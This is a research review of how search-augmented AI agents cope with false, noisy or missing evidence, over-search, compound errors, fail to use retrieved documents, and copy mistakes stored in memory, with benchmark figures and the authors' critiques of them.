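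To credit caution, Rousseau and colleagues define a reliability-aware score. They multiply the observed shares of trustworthy, relevant and factual documents to get a reliability ρ, and then score each run:

- 1 if the answer is correct
- 1 − ρ if the agent abstains or runs out of searches
- 0 if the answer is wrong or malformed

At 0% quality, ρ is zero, so an agent that always abstained would get a perfect score. At this level, GPT-5-mini at high effort scored 0.96 with 27% of its answers correct, while Search-R1 scored 0.37 with 35% correct. The score distinguishes caution from overconfidence, but an agent that runs 100 fruitless searches before abstaining scores the same as one that says "I don't know" immediately.

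Detecting poor documents did not guarantee a better answer. When every document was irrelevant, SpiqaDR flagged this in nearly all the sampled reasoning steps on HotpotQA and nearly 80% of those on BrowseComp-Plus. It still answered 52.2% of the questions incorrectly overall.

### Answers from memory

When every relevant document was false, the systems still answered 34% of HotpotQA questions correctly on average, compared with 0.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. The HotpotQA figure may reflect memory rather than resistance to false evidence. To check this, Rousseau and colleagues ran the systems without a search tool. GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 65.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and even Search-R1 answered 32%. No system scored above 2% on BrowseComp-Plus.

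Without a no-document baseline, a HotpotQA score mixes what an agent found with what its model already knew. GPT-5-mini answered 60% of questions correctly when given entirely false documents, but it answered 65.5% correctly with no documents at all. Guessing can also raise scores on questions that compare two things, where a blind choice is often right half the time. Without searching, SpiqaDR scored 56.8% on these questions and 10.9% on questions that require linking one fact to another.

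BrowseComp-Plus avoids the problem, but on that benchmark DeepStress makes the truth easier to spot than it would be on the web. The simulator generates each false document separately, so false claims tend to contradict one another, while true documents draw on the same evidence. In the 50% condition, an agent could search several times and trust the claims that recur.

### When the same falsehood keeps coming back

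Real errors do recur, and Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeated errors in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by altering real search results. Their agents searched the web freely and got up to five results per call. Another model rewrote the results to contain a false answer, using the same one every time an agent searched on a given question. When the question was who is Germany's chancellor, the plausible false answer was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave", and the unrelated one was "11".

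Across 14 models and 418 questions, agents gave a plausible false answer in 68.0% of the runs where one appeared in the search results. The rate was 36.9% for invented names or impossible values and 12.6% for unrelated values. Adopting an answer from a search is not always a fault, since the web may have information that the model lacks, particularly about facts that change. But the plausible false answer also replaced the right one 56.4% of the time on questions that a model had answered correctly without searching in at least two of three tries. That rate stayed above half even for facts that never change. For example, all 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a search.

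More capable models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted the plausible falsehood in roughly half of their runs on a subset of the questions. It replaced 33% to 40% of the answers they had known.

As with SpiqaDR, models often expressed doubts in their reasoning but not in their answers. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries from runs in which it adopted the falsehood, but none of the final answers warned the user. Instructing six models to verify conflicting results with further searches lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0%, with no loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Verification was difficult in this test because a second search returned the same false value. The instruction could help more on the open web, where an independent source may disagree.

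### AgentNoiseBench and the timing of errors

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with tools that failed outright, returned partial data, gave wrong or misleading output, or buried the useful part in redundant text. In customer-service and similar tasks, it also added noise to the user's instructions. A language model generated the noise from a prompt tuned to reduce one strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable.

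Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% relative to the clean score. Wang and colleagues report a 16.8% drop on the search tasks, which drew on HotpotQA and a similar question set, but the scores they list imply a drop closer to 20%. GPT-5.2's score on these tasks fell from 0.49 to 0.37. The listed search scores fell by about 22% for models using extended reasoning, compared with 18% for the rest. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models often mistook noise for a meaningful signal and built an argument around it.

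Outright tool failures did the most harm, more than misleading or redundant output. They leave the agent with an error message and no evidence to reason from.

For most models, noise in the middle of a trajectory hurt more than noise near the start or the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is cautious early on, readily takes in new text in the middle as it acts on what it has gathered, and has few choices left by the end. This is a conjecture, but it fits their finding that tool noise kept the entropy of the model's output high from the middle of the trajectory onwards.

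### Searching when it cannot help

DeepStress agents often responded to bad documents by searching more, and their average cost per question nearly doubled as document quality fell from 100% to 0%. More searching helps only if there is an answer to find. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones ask about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The right response to these is to abstain or point out the problem.

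Nine models answered questions with and without search. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from a reported 54.7% to 47.7%. These averages overstate the fall in abstention for most models. The nine abstention scores without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%, and one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the drop because its score fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Average abstention for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search does seem to make models more likely to answer, but for most of them the effect was small and the gain on answerable questions was much larger.

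To measure waste, Xie and colleagues divide total cost by the number of correct responses, counting a proper abstention as correct. The cost of one question is

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

where the weights reflect typical prices. They then capped the number of searches o4-mini could make, at values from 0 to 19. Accuracy over both kinds of question was 57.4% with no search, 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three, and it never rose above that. Abstention slid from 52.3% to 46.3% as the cap went from 0 to 19. The cost per correct response climbed from 722 tokens to 3,527 with one search and 9,120 with up to nineteen. In their main comparison the same model, allowed ten searches, cost only 1,020, so the two tests seem to have used different settings. The capped test is a better guide to the trend than to the typical bill.

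In another test, Xie and colleagues cut each successful trajectory short to find the fewest searches that still gave a correct response. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%, or about one unnecessary search for every four questions. The method probably overstates the excess because it treats any searches after a lucky early guess as unnecessary.

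Poor retrieval raised cost far more than it lowered accuracy. When the models searched a noisy collection of web pages with Wikipedia removed, the cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high as with current Wikipedia. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 70.1%, and abstention did not change. The cost measure includes tokens read, so longer pages may explain part of the increase. The small loss of accuracy does not contradict DeepStress, because a noisy collection still contains many true and relevant pages, and the models could answer many of the questions without retrieval.

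Models abstained on unanswerable questions less than 20% of the time when all the retrieved evidence appeared to support some answer, and about 90% of the time or more when all of it indicated that the question had no answer. The documents explain only part of this gap, because the questions in the two groups also differ. Evidence that a question has no answer is rare, since few people write about what is unknown. Adding ten documents with such evidence per question to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps partly because they ranked too low for the search to return them.

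Earlier turns in a conversation also affected abstention. Xie and colleagues kept the last question fixed and varied what came before it, in conversations of up to nine turns with GPT-4o-mini. The model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones, while abstention held steady or improved slightly after a run of unanswerable ones. Length alone therefore does not explain the decline, and the model seems to have continued its earlier behavior. The result comes from one fairly old model.

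Adding examples of proper abstention to the prompt raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4% in six models, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points. Models can also be trained with rewards that discourage needless searches.

### How errors could compound

Every search gives an agent another chance to pick up something false. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of adopting an error at each search, independent of earlier searches, and never drops an error. The share of trajectories still error-free after n searches is then 0.95ⁿ, or about 36% after 20 searches.

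*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. The chance of success falls to 50% at about the 14th search. With a risk of 1% per search, it falls to 50% at the 69th, so a modest improvement per step matters a great deal in long trajectories.

Now let the agent recover. If a is the chance of adopting an error, r the chance at each step of discarding it, and cₜ the share of trajectories that are clean at step t, then

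cₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)cₜ + r(1 − cₜ)

The share of trajectories free of adopted errors settles at r / (a + r). With a = 5% and r = 20%, that is 80%, and the share is almost exactly 80% by step 20. Only 36% of trajectories have never adopted an error by then. The others in the 80% adopted one and later dropped it, perhaps after it had shaped several queries.

The result depends heavily on what recovery means:

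| Chance of adopting an error per search | Recovery | Clean after 20 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 36% |
| 5% | One 20% chance to catch each error, at once | 44% |
| 5% | 10% chance at every later step | 68% |
| 5% | 20% chance at every later step | 80% |
| 10% | None | 12% |

An agent that keeps re-examining its earlier conclusions does far better than one that checks each result once and moves on. There is little evidence on which kind of agent is more realistic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a study in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, and the strongest of the three models tested corrected 16.7%. Those figures are close to 20%, but they come from older models that were not searching. They also measure the share of errors corrected, not a new chance of correction at every step, so they fit the 44% row better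 than the 80% row.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, and it can fail in either direction. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the history. Models without extended reasoning, even very large ones, made more mistakes later when the history contained more errors. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning did not show this effect. If search agents do, the 36% figure is too optimistic. AgentNoiseBench's finding about the middle of a trajectory is also evidence against a constant risk.

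Risk also varies between questions, which has the opposite effect. If one question in ten carries a 50% risk per search and the rest carry none, the average is still 5%, but about 90% of trajectories stay clean after 20 searches because the errors are concentrated in the same few questions. Also, not every adopted error spoils the final answer. The calculation shows how much the outcome depends on whether the agent recovers from errors, but it is not a forecast for any real agent.

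### What simulation leaves out

DeepStress gives the agent one document at a time, whereas a real search returns a page of results that the agent can compare before relying on any of them. Rousseau and colleagues chose this design to control the evidence, and they note that it excludes conflicts within a single set of results. The agents also had no second tool for opening pages or following links, and no separate component to rerank or summarize the results.

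*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) evaluates simulated search more strictly, comparing its results with those of real tools and checking, among other things, that the ranking is realistic, that no important result is missing, and that similar queries get broadly consistent results. In DeepStress's 50% factuality condition, a repeated query may well return a document that contradicts the earlier one. An agent using a real search engine would seldom get such a clear warning that a result may be wrong.

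The errors in the false documents are also extreme. The instructions called for severe errors, and the annotators found some of them easy to recognize with prior knowledge of the subject. A page that places Debussy in the 17th century is easier to reject than one that gives the wrong year for a premiere. Agents that answered confidently from pages with severe errors would probably do no better with subtler ones, but an agent that rejected those pages might still accept the wrong year.

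## What recorded searches show about how agents fail

When an agent searches a real collection of documents, researchers don't control what it reads. If they know which documents contain the evidence for each question, they can still work out afterwards why the agent failed, because the search record shows whether it ever retrieved those documents.

### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, analyzed the trajectories of six open-weight agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with labeled evidence documents for each question. To make these labels, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it propose web pages to support every clue. Fourteen students then marked the supporting passages, looked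 for more pages where these were not enough, and dropped the questions they could not fully support. A question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 gold documents, which contain the answer or let a reader derive it. The rest of the roughly 100,000 pages in the collection come from Google searches on parts of the questions, so they include many hard negatives.

All six agents used the same search program, which returned the first 512 tokens of five documents per query. They could also open a document in full. Liu and colleagues sort every wrong or missing answer into one of two classes:

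- a retrieval gap, if the agent never retrieved a gold document
- a utilization gap, if it retrieved at least one and still failed

| Agent | Correct (%) | Gold documents found (%) | No final answer (%) | Median searches | Median context (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 9.8 | 14 | 52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 16.5 | 22 | 68 |
| Deepseek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 21 | 72 |
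| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 1.3 | 19 | 66 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 38.0 | 30 | 84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 12.8 | 33 | 86 |

Retrieval gaps made up 48.0% of Kimi K2.6's failures, 56.9% of Tongyi DeepResearch's, and between 51.6% and 64.1% for each of the other four agents. Utilization gaps made up the rest. The 64.1% figure is probably for gpt-oss-120b, because it found no gold document on about 40% of the questions and failed on 62%. In 55% to 67% of retrieval gaps, depending on the agent, the agent had found no evidence documents at all.

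These shares include runs that ended without an answer. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the usual reason was that its context filled up. Among runs that gave a wrong answer, the share with retrieval gaps falls to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch and 24.4% for Kimi K2.6. So when Kimi K2.6 gave a wrong answer, it had usually retrieved a gold document.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes far fewer failures to missing evidence. The study ran eight open-weight agents on five sets of hard search questions and assigned one root cause to each of 1,243 failures, with one person judging each case. In 22.8% of the failures, the agent never looked for the key evidence. In 27.2%, it mishandled its candidate answers, for example by settling on one that matched only some of the clues. In 19.1%, it accepted a candidate that broke an explicit condition of the question.

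The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Liang and colleagues kept only failures that an annotator could explain from the trajectory alone, which probably excluded many cases where the agent never came near the answer. They also labeled the earliest decisive mistake, whereas Liu and colleagues recorded what the agent had found by the end. If an agent settles on the wrong person at its fifth search and never looks for the right one, Liang and colleagues would call the failure candidate mismanagement, while Liu and colleagues would call it a retrieval gap. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the 1,243 failures, so many of the others were probably also retrieval gaps.

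### Search effort and accuracy

Across the six agents, accuracy rose with recall, meaning the average share of a question's evidence documents that an agent had found by its 25th search. The correlation between recall and accuracy was 0.99, compared with 0.16 between context size and accuracy. The agents that searched most were not the most accurate. GLM 5.1 scored highest with a median of 14 searches, and gpt-oss-120b scored lowest with a median of 33.

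A correlation over six agents is weak evidence about causes. A more capable model may both write better queries and reason better about the results, so recall and accuracy could rise together even if the extra evidence barely helped. The agents also differ in size, training and other ways, and six are too few to adjust for these differences.

Six agents are also too few to show that context size does not matter. When Liu and colleagues resampled the questions, the correlation for context stayed between −0.06 and 0.35, but that range accounts only for variation in the choice of questions. If the six agents are treated as a sample from a larger population, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.75 to 0.86. The same interval for recall is about 0.91 to 1.00, so chance is unlikely to explain that correlation, though a shared cause remains plausible.

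The relationship between searching and accuracy can reverse depending on which agents are tested. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests, more searching went with higher accuracy. GPT-5 and o3 made more than 20 searches per question and easily beat models that made fewer than two. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high, its searches rose from about 2 to 24 and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. More searching probably helps a model that hardly searches, but all six of the later agents already searched a great deal.

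### The long tail of unproductive searches

Liu and colleagues divide each trajectory into episodes of one search plus any documents the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes brought in no new evidence document. Much of this is unavoidable because each question has only about six evidence documents. An agent that searches 30 times can average at most about six productive searches, so at least about 80% of its searches will be unproductive. A search that only rules out a wrong candidate also counts as unproductive.

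Depending on the model, the median trajectory found its last new evidence between the third episode (Qwen3.5) and the ninth (Tongyi DeepResearch and Kimi K2.6). GLM 5.1 then continued for a median of one more episode, and gpt-oss-120b for 19. Failed trajectories were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, and their unproductive tails, the episodes after the last new evidence, were 3.0 to 6.1 times as long. The tail also fills the context, where search snippets took up 66% to 85% of the space and documents the agents had opened took up 2% to 16%.

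Liu and colleagues think the agents kept searching mainly because they still lacked the answer. In failed trajectories, the agents had found only 27% to 45% of the gold documents, compared with about 92% in successful ones. This differs from the over-searching described earlier, where the questions were unanswerable and there was nothing to find. Stopping sooner would therefore save money but fix few wrong answers. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that an agent would have given the same answer with less time to check it.

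Searches this long may be unusual in practice. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examines 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to a research search service, and over 90% of the sessions with several turns had at most ten steps. The logs have no relevance labels, so they don't show how often those shorter searches succeeded.

### Comparing agents on the same question

Hard questions could produce both long searches and wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. When agents disagreed on the answer, the correct ones had made an average of 14 fewer searches than the incorrect ones.

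The comparison rules out the difficulty of the question as an explanation, but not differences between the agents. An agent that already suspects the answer can search for it by name and retrieve the gold document that way, so its knowledge would have caused the retrieval. The 2.2% also shows that agents almost never succeeded from memory or from a useful document that the annotators had missed. A large difference is unsurprising, because gold documents are by definition the ones that contain the answer. The more surprising result is that agents still failed 26.2% of the time after retrieving one.

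To check their findings on the open web, Liu and colleagues ran four of the agents on 200 questions from the original BrowseComp, using a commercial search service. The web's documents aren't labeled for these questions, so a language model judged whether each agent had gathered sufficient facts. Accuracy again correlated strongly with this measure of coverage (r = 0.99) and only weakly with the number of calls (r = 0.12). GLM 5.1 again scored highest, with 64.0%, and made the fewest calls. Retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of failures. These results support the earlier findings, but they rest on four agents and one model's judgment of what counts as sufficient.

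### Why a utilization gap does not prove distraction

*Demystifying Deep Search* also found that 25 models struggled to use evidence even when they had enough of it. Other text in the context may distract an agent from the answer, but this utilization gap can have several other causes.

An agent counted as having a utilization gap may never have seen the answer. Chen and colleagues calculated that the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document for 86.5% of the questions. On the other 13.5%, an agent could retrieve a gold document, leave it unopened and still count as having a utilization gap. In 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, the agent had found only some of the gold documents, and so had only part of what it needed.

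Scoring may also account for some cases. Liu and colleagues compared wrong answers with the correct ones letter by letter and classed 19.9% of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers as differing only in format or small details. They suggest that tidying the text would recover roughly that share. This is probably too optimistic, because their similarity threshold of 0.6 is low enough to include factual errors such as "1913" for "1912", which scores 0.75.

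Models also make mistakes when there is nothing to distract them. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the evidence documents directly, with no searching, and it still failed on 12.5% of the questions. It did no better with the gold documents alone. In another case, GLM 5.1 misread the question before any document could mislead it. The question described a US state through a chain of clues and asked for its bird. GLM 5.1 thought the clue about bordering a region of a neighboring country allowed a foreign answer. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away every clue that did not fit, and answered "Himalayan Monal" after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another and reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird after 37 searches.

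Distraction can also cause a retrieval gap, if a misleading early result leads the agent to write later queries that miss the evidence. Neither class therefore measures distraction. Measuring it would require repeated runs with and without the suspect documents.

Liang and colleagues took 213 failed trajectories of Kimi K2.6, cut each one at the step where their auditing program located the decisive error, and let the agent continue with a general instruction to reconsider. This rescued 12 runs (5.6%), while restarting from scratch rescued 20 (9.4%). Keeping the earlier text may have made the agent more likely to persist in its mistake, but the gap is only eight runs, and a smaller agent showed almost no difference. An instruction written for the specific mistake rescued 17.4%.

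### One-word changes and second attempts

Small changes in a query's wording can affect whether an agent finds the evidence. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) changed a single word in agents' queries by substituting a synonym, adding a keyword or deleting one. They ran the original and changed queries through the same search engine, turned each set of results into an embedding and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Many pairs scored below 0.6. The score measures how similar the two sets of results are, not whether both contain the evidence. Deleting a keyword can also change the query's meaning.

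Fu and colleagues also changed one word in the first query of complete runs, and some answers that had been right became wrong. Part of this is due to chance, since an agent built on GPT-4o answered 8.3% of questions correctly in only one of two runs even when the query was unchanged.

An agent that has missed evidence usually fails to find it by searching again. *Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) added a separate auditor model that can refuse the agent's request to stop if the evidence the agent has kept looks insufficient. In 1,667 refusals, the agent had not yet retrieved all the gold documents, and it went on to find at least one of the missing ones in 347 of these cases (20.8%). In another 1,277 refusals, the agent had already retrieved every gold document, so new searches could not add any.

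These figures count refusals, and one question can produce several, so they do not give the share of questions that the auditor rescued. The auditor helped overall. Without it, the share of evidence documents in the agent's final selection fell from 57.8% to 52.1%.

### Giving the retriever the agent's reasoning

Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval gaps come from the agents' queries, not the retriever, because six agents with the same retriever found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the gold documents. This explains the differences between agents, but a better retriever could still help all of them. When the BrowseComp-Plus team replaced BM25, a keyword-matching method, with the retriever that Liu and colleagues later used, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% and it made slightly fewer searches. Because the agent and the questions stayed the same, this is much stronger evidence of causation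 than a correlation across agents.

In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that joins the agent's reasoning to its query and computes one embedding from both. Before each search, an agent explains in its reasoning what it is looking for, but an ordinary retriever receives only the query. One agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and the retriever returned pages about video game studios. The agent's reasoning just before the search made clear that it wanted a Grammy-winning composer of dance music.

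The team also trained the retriever on 5,238 searches from successful runs of Tongyi DeepResearch on other questions. For each search, a language model that knew the final answer ranked the candidate documents. Training then moved the embedding of the search closer to the top document and away from the bottom seven. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Retriever | Tongyi DeepResearch | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 |
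|---|---|---|---|
| Query only, no added training | 48.67 | 47.59 | 50.48 |
| Reasoning and query, no added training | 55.54 | 51.33 | 50.90 |
| Query only, trained | 59.40 | 59.16 | 57.47 |
| Reasoning and query, trained | 66.27 | 66.99 | 64.66 |

For Tongyi DeepResearch, the reasoning alone added 6.9 points, training alone added 10.7, and the two together added 17.6. The reasoning did almost nothing for GLM-4.7 until the team trained the retriever, so the gain without training depends on the agent. Without training, GLM-4.7's recall did not improve either, which fits the view that accuracy rises because agents find more evidence. With the full method, Tongyi DeepResearch found 78.9% of the evidence documents instead of 59.9%. Its average number of searches fell from 31.0 to 25.9, as one would expect if agents search for longer mainly because they fail to find the evidence.

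More context did not always help the retriever. Chen and colleagues trained a version that received earlier queries, reasoning and retrieved documents along with the current query. Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy was 60.0% with this version, compared with 59.4% when the retriever received the query alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that irrelevant documents from one search interfered with the next. In 11.45% of the runs with added context, the agent never found an evidence document, and those runs averaged 37 searches, compared with 27 overall.

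## Studies of agents that retrieve past attempts and reasoning

A retrieved document can supply a missing fact, but it does not help an agent that has the facts and lacks a method for using them. Records of earlier work might help, because they contain a method as well as a result. Some systems retrieve reasoning traces that a model generated while solving other problems, and others retrieve agents' past attempts. Agents tend to copy these records, so both good methods and mistakes can spread.

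### Reasoning traces for hard problems

Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, tested whether old reasoning traces help models solve new problems. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text.) They used traces that Gemini-2-thinking had written for about 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. For each new problem, a retriever found the three closest pieces of text and added them to the prompt, with an instruction to use any helpful hints and strategies. The model then answered in a single pass.

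The main test was the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics contests. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Retrieved text | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Random passages | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath) | 85.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Full reasoning traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 512-token pieces of traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |

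Passages from OpenWebMath, a collection of 6.4 million documents, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 78.3 to 63.3. That is ten points below its score with random passages, which fits the earlier evidence that text close to the topic distracts models most. Pieces of reasoning traces raised the score from 78.3 to 85.0. GPT-OSS-120B did no better with full traces, which average 1,641 words, than with random passages.

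The rise to 85.0 means four more problems solved, 51 instead of 47. Arabzadeh and colleagues report averages over eight attempts per problem, but every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems solved out of 60, which would be rare for such averages. If each problem was scored only once, a gain of four could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain of 16 problems. Random passages left its score unchanged, so the extra text alone did not produce the gain. On graduate-level science questions and programming problems, trace pieces raised all three models' scores by only 1.0 to 3.5 points.

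### Three ways to rewrite a trace

Raw traces are long and full of dead ends, so Arabzadeh and colleagues had a small model, Gemini-2-Flash-Lite, rewrite them in advance. All three versions of the collection together cost $64.74. The forms are:

- structural normalization, a list of at most seven steps with the failed attempts removed
- semantic distillation, three increasingly short summaries that end in a single core idea
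- reflection, a list of likely mistakes, why they are tempting and how to catch them, with a brief note on the right approach

In one source problem, the task is to find how many coins were flipped if the chance of at most one tail is 3/16. The original trace has 3,867 tokens. The list of steps has 391 tokens. Its steps are to set (1 + n)/2ⁿ equal to 3/16, try whole numbers until n = 5 works, and note that the expression keeps falling, so no other answer exists. The reflection has 630 tokens and includes a warning against assuming without proof that there is only one solution.

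For the large models, rewriting made little difference on AIME. GPT-5 reached 93.3 with reflections and Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 83.3 with semantic distillation, but GPT-OSS-120B scored lower with each of the three forms than with raw pieces (85.0). Each model's average score across the three forms was slightly lower than its score with raw pieces.

Smaller models benefited more clearly. On MATH, an easier set of contest problems from 2021, raw pieces lowered Mathstral-7B's score from 47.5 to 45.0, while lists of steps raised it to 61.1. OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B's score fell from 63.0 to 61.0 with raw pieces and rose to 72.2 with lists. Two other models gained one or two points from raw pieces and about seven from lists. A weak model may be unable to pick out the useful part of a rambling trace, and rewriting the trace as a list of steps does this for it.

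Gemini-2.5-Flash also failed to solve one AIME problem with raw traces. The problem calls two finite sets of integers "cousins" if they are the same size, share no elements, and can be paired so that the numbers in each pair differ by exactly 1. It asks for the size of the smallest set with exactly 4,040 cousins. A run of k numbers spaced two apart has k + 1 cousins, and the counts for separate runs multiply. Since 4,040 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, the runs need 1, 1, 1, 4 and 100 numbers, for a total of 107.

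The model failed in all eight attempts without retrieval, and full traces did not help. With reflections, it solved the problem in seven of eight. The printed extracts from these reflections give general advice, such as testing a claim on concrete examples, and do not include the rule about runs. The experiment limited answers to 16,000 tokens, and all eight attempts without retrieval broke off mid-sentence, so the advice may have helped mainly by getting the model to an answer sooner. Retrieval may also shorten GPT-5's reasoning, since its cost per question fell from 1.22 to 1.04 cents with the best rewritten traces, even though the prompts were longer.

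### Checks for overlap with the test questions

If the collection contained the test questions, the model could copy the answers. The best protection is that the AIME problems are newer than the source collections. Arabzadeh and colleagues also checked the collection for overlap with the test questions. They divided the number of 13-token runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both, and removed any item that scored above 0.05, which was about 1.8% of the data.

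After the filtering, no retrieved trace exceeded the limit for the AIME, science or programming questions. This is weak evidence against contamination, because the overlap score falls as a trace gets longer. If each word counts as one token, a 60-word question contains 48 runs of 13 tokens and a 1,641-word trace contains 1,629. A trace that quoted the whole question would score only 48/1,629, or about 0.03, and pass. The large gains on MATH deserve the most caution, since that set is old enough that the source collections may include its problems.

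### How agents copy stored mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, examined what happens when an agent keeps adding its own attempts to memory. They used three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans the path of a car, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and retrieved between one and four of them per task. The table gives success rates in percent for four rules about what to store:

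| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that agree with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none, though the difference was clear for only two of the agents. Storing only attempts that agreed with the known answer worked best. Xiong and colleagues meant this rule to stand in for a careful human reviewer, but few agents in practice have a person checking every task. Having a language model approve attempts is easier to arrange, and doing so improved performance on health records but reduced it on driving.

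The researchers attribute these results to imitation. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience following. The correlation does not prove that the agents copied, since similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers.

A comparison with error-free memory is more convincing. Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better, and because only the stored paths differed, errors in those paths must have lowered its performance. The gap widened over time when the agent stored every attempt or only those a language model approved. When it stored only attempts that agreed with the known answer, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own attempts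 than with the corrected ones.

The widening gap is consistent with errors spreading from task to task, as the agent copies a flawed path, stores the result, and later copies that result. But the gap could also widen without any new errors. As the memory grows, the closest stored task becomes more similar to the new one, and the agent may copy the stored path and its flaws more faithfully.

### When an old error becomes a new rule

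Many agents condense their past attempts into general rules, which are shorter and easier to reuse. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a faulty rule can do lasting damage. In propagation, the agent retrieves the rule and follows it again. In reproduction, the rule shapes a new attempt, and the agent later writes a new rule with the same fault from the record of that attempt. Deleting the original rule prevents further propagation, but the attempts it shaped and any rules derived from them remain in memory.

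They write the chance that one round of rule-writing adds a faulty rule through reproduction as

q × α × η

where q is the chance that the agent draws on an attempt made under a faulty rule, α is the chance that the new rule is then faulty, and η is the chance that the agent stores it. If the values were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the result would be 9%. A high α would not by itself show that errors reproduce, because rules drawn from sound attempts might be faulty just as often. Faults are also hard to identify. Wang and colleagues flag rules according to how well later tasks go when agents use them, which does not establish that the rules caused the failures.

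The proposed design, Anti-Persistence, stores attempts and their outcomes but no rules. For each task, the agent either reads similar past attempts directly or uses them to write guidance, which it discards after the task. The guidance can be actions to imitate, a general strategy or mistakes to avoid. The agent usually picks the option that has worked best on similar tasks, after subtracting a small penalty for the extra model call that guidance requires.

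Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B in three simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of training tasks, adding to its memory as it went. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and gave the agent separate test tasks. These are the average success rates after the tenth round, over the nine combinations of model and environment:

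| Memory | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6 |
| Stored rules | 49.0 |
| Stored attempts and rules | 49.3 |
| Stored attempts | 53.5 |
| Stored attempts with temporary guidance | 59.9 |

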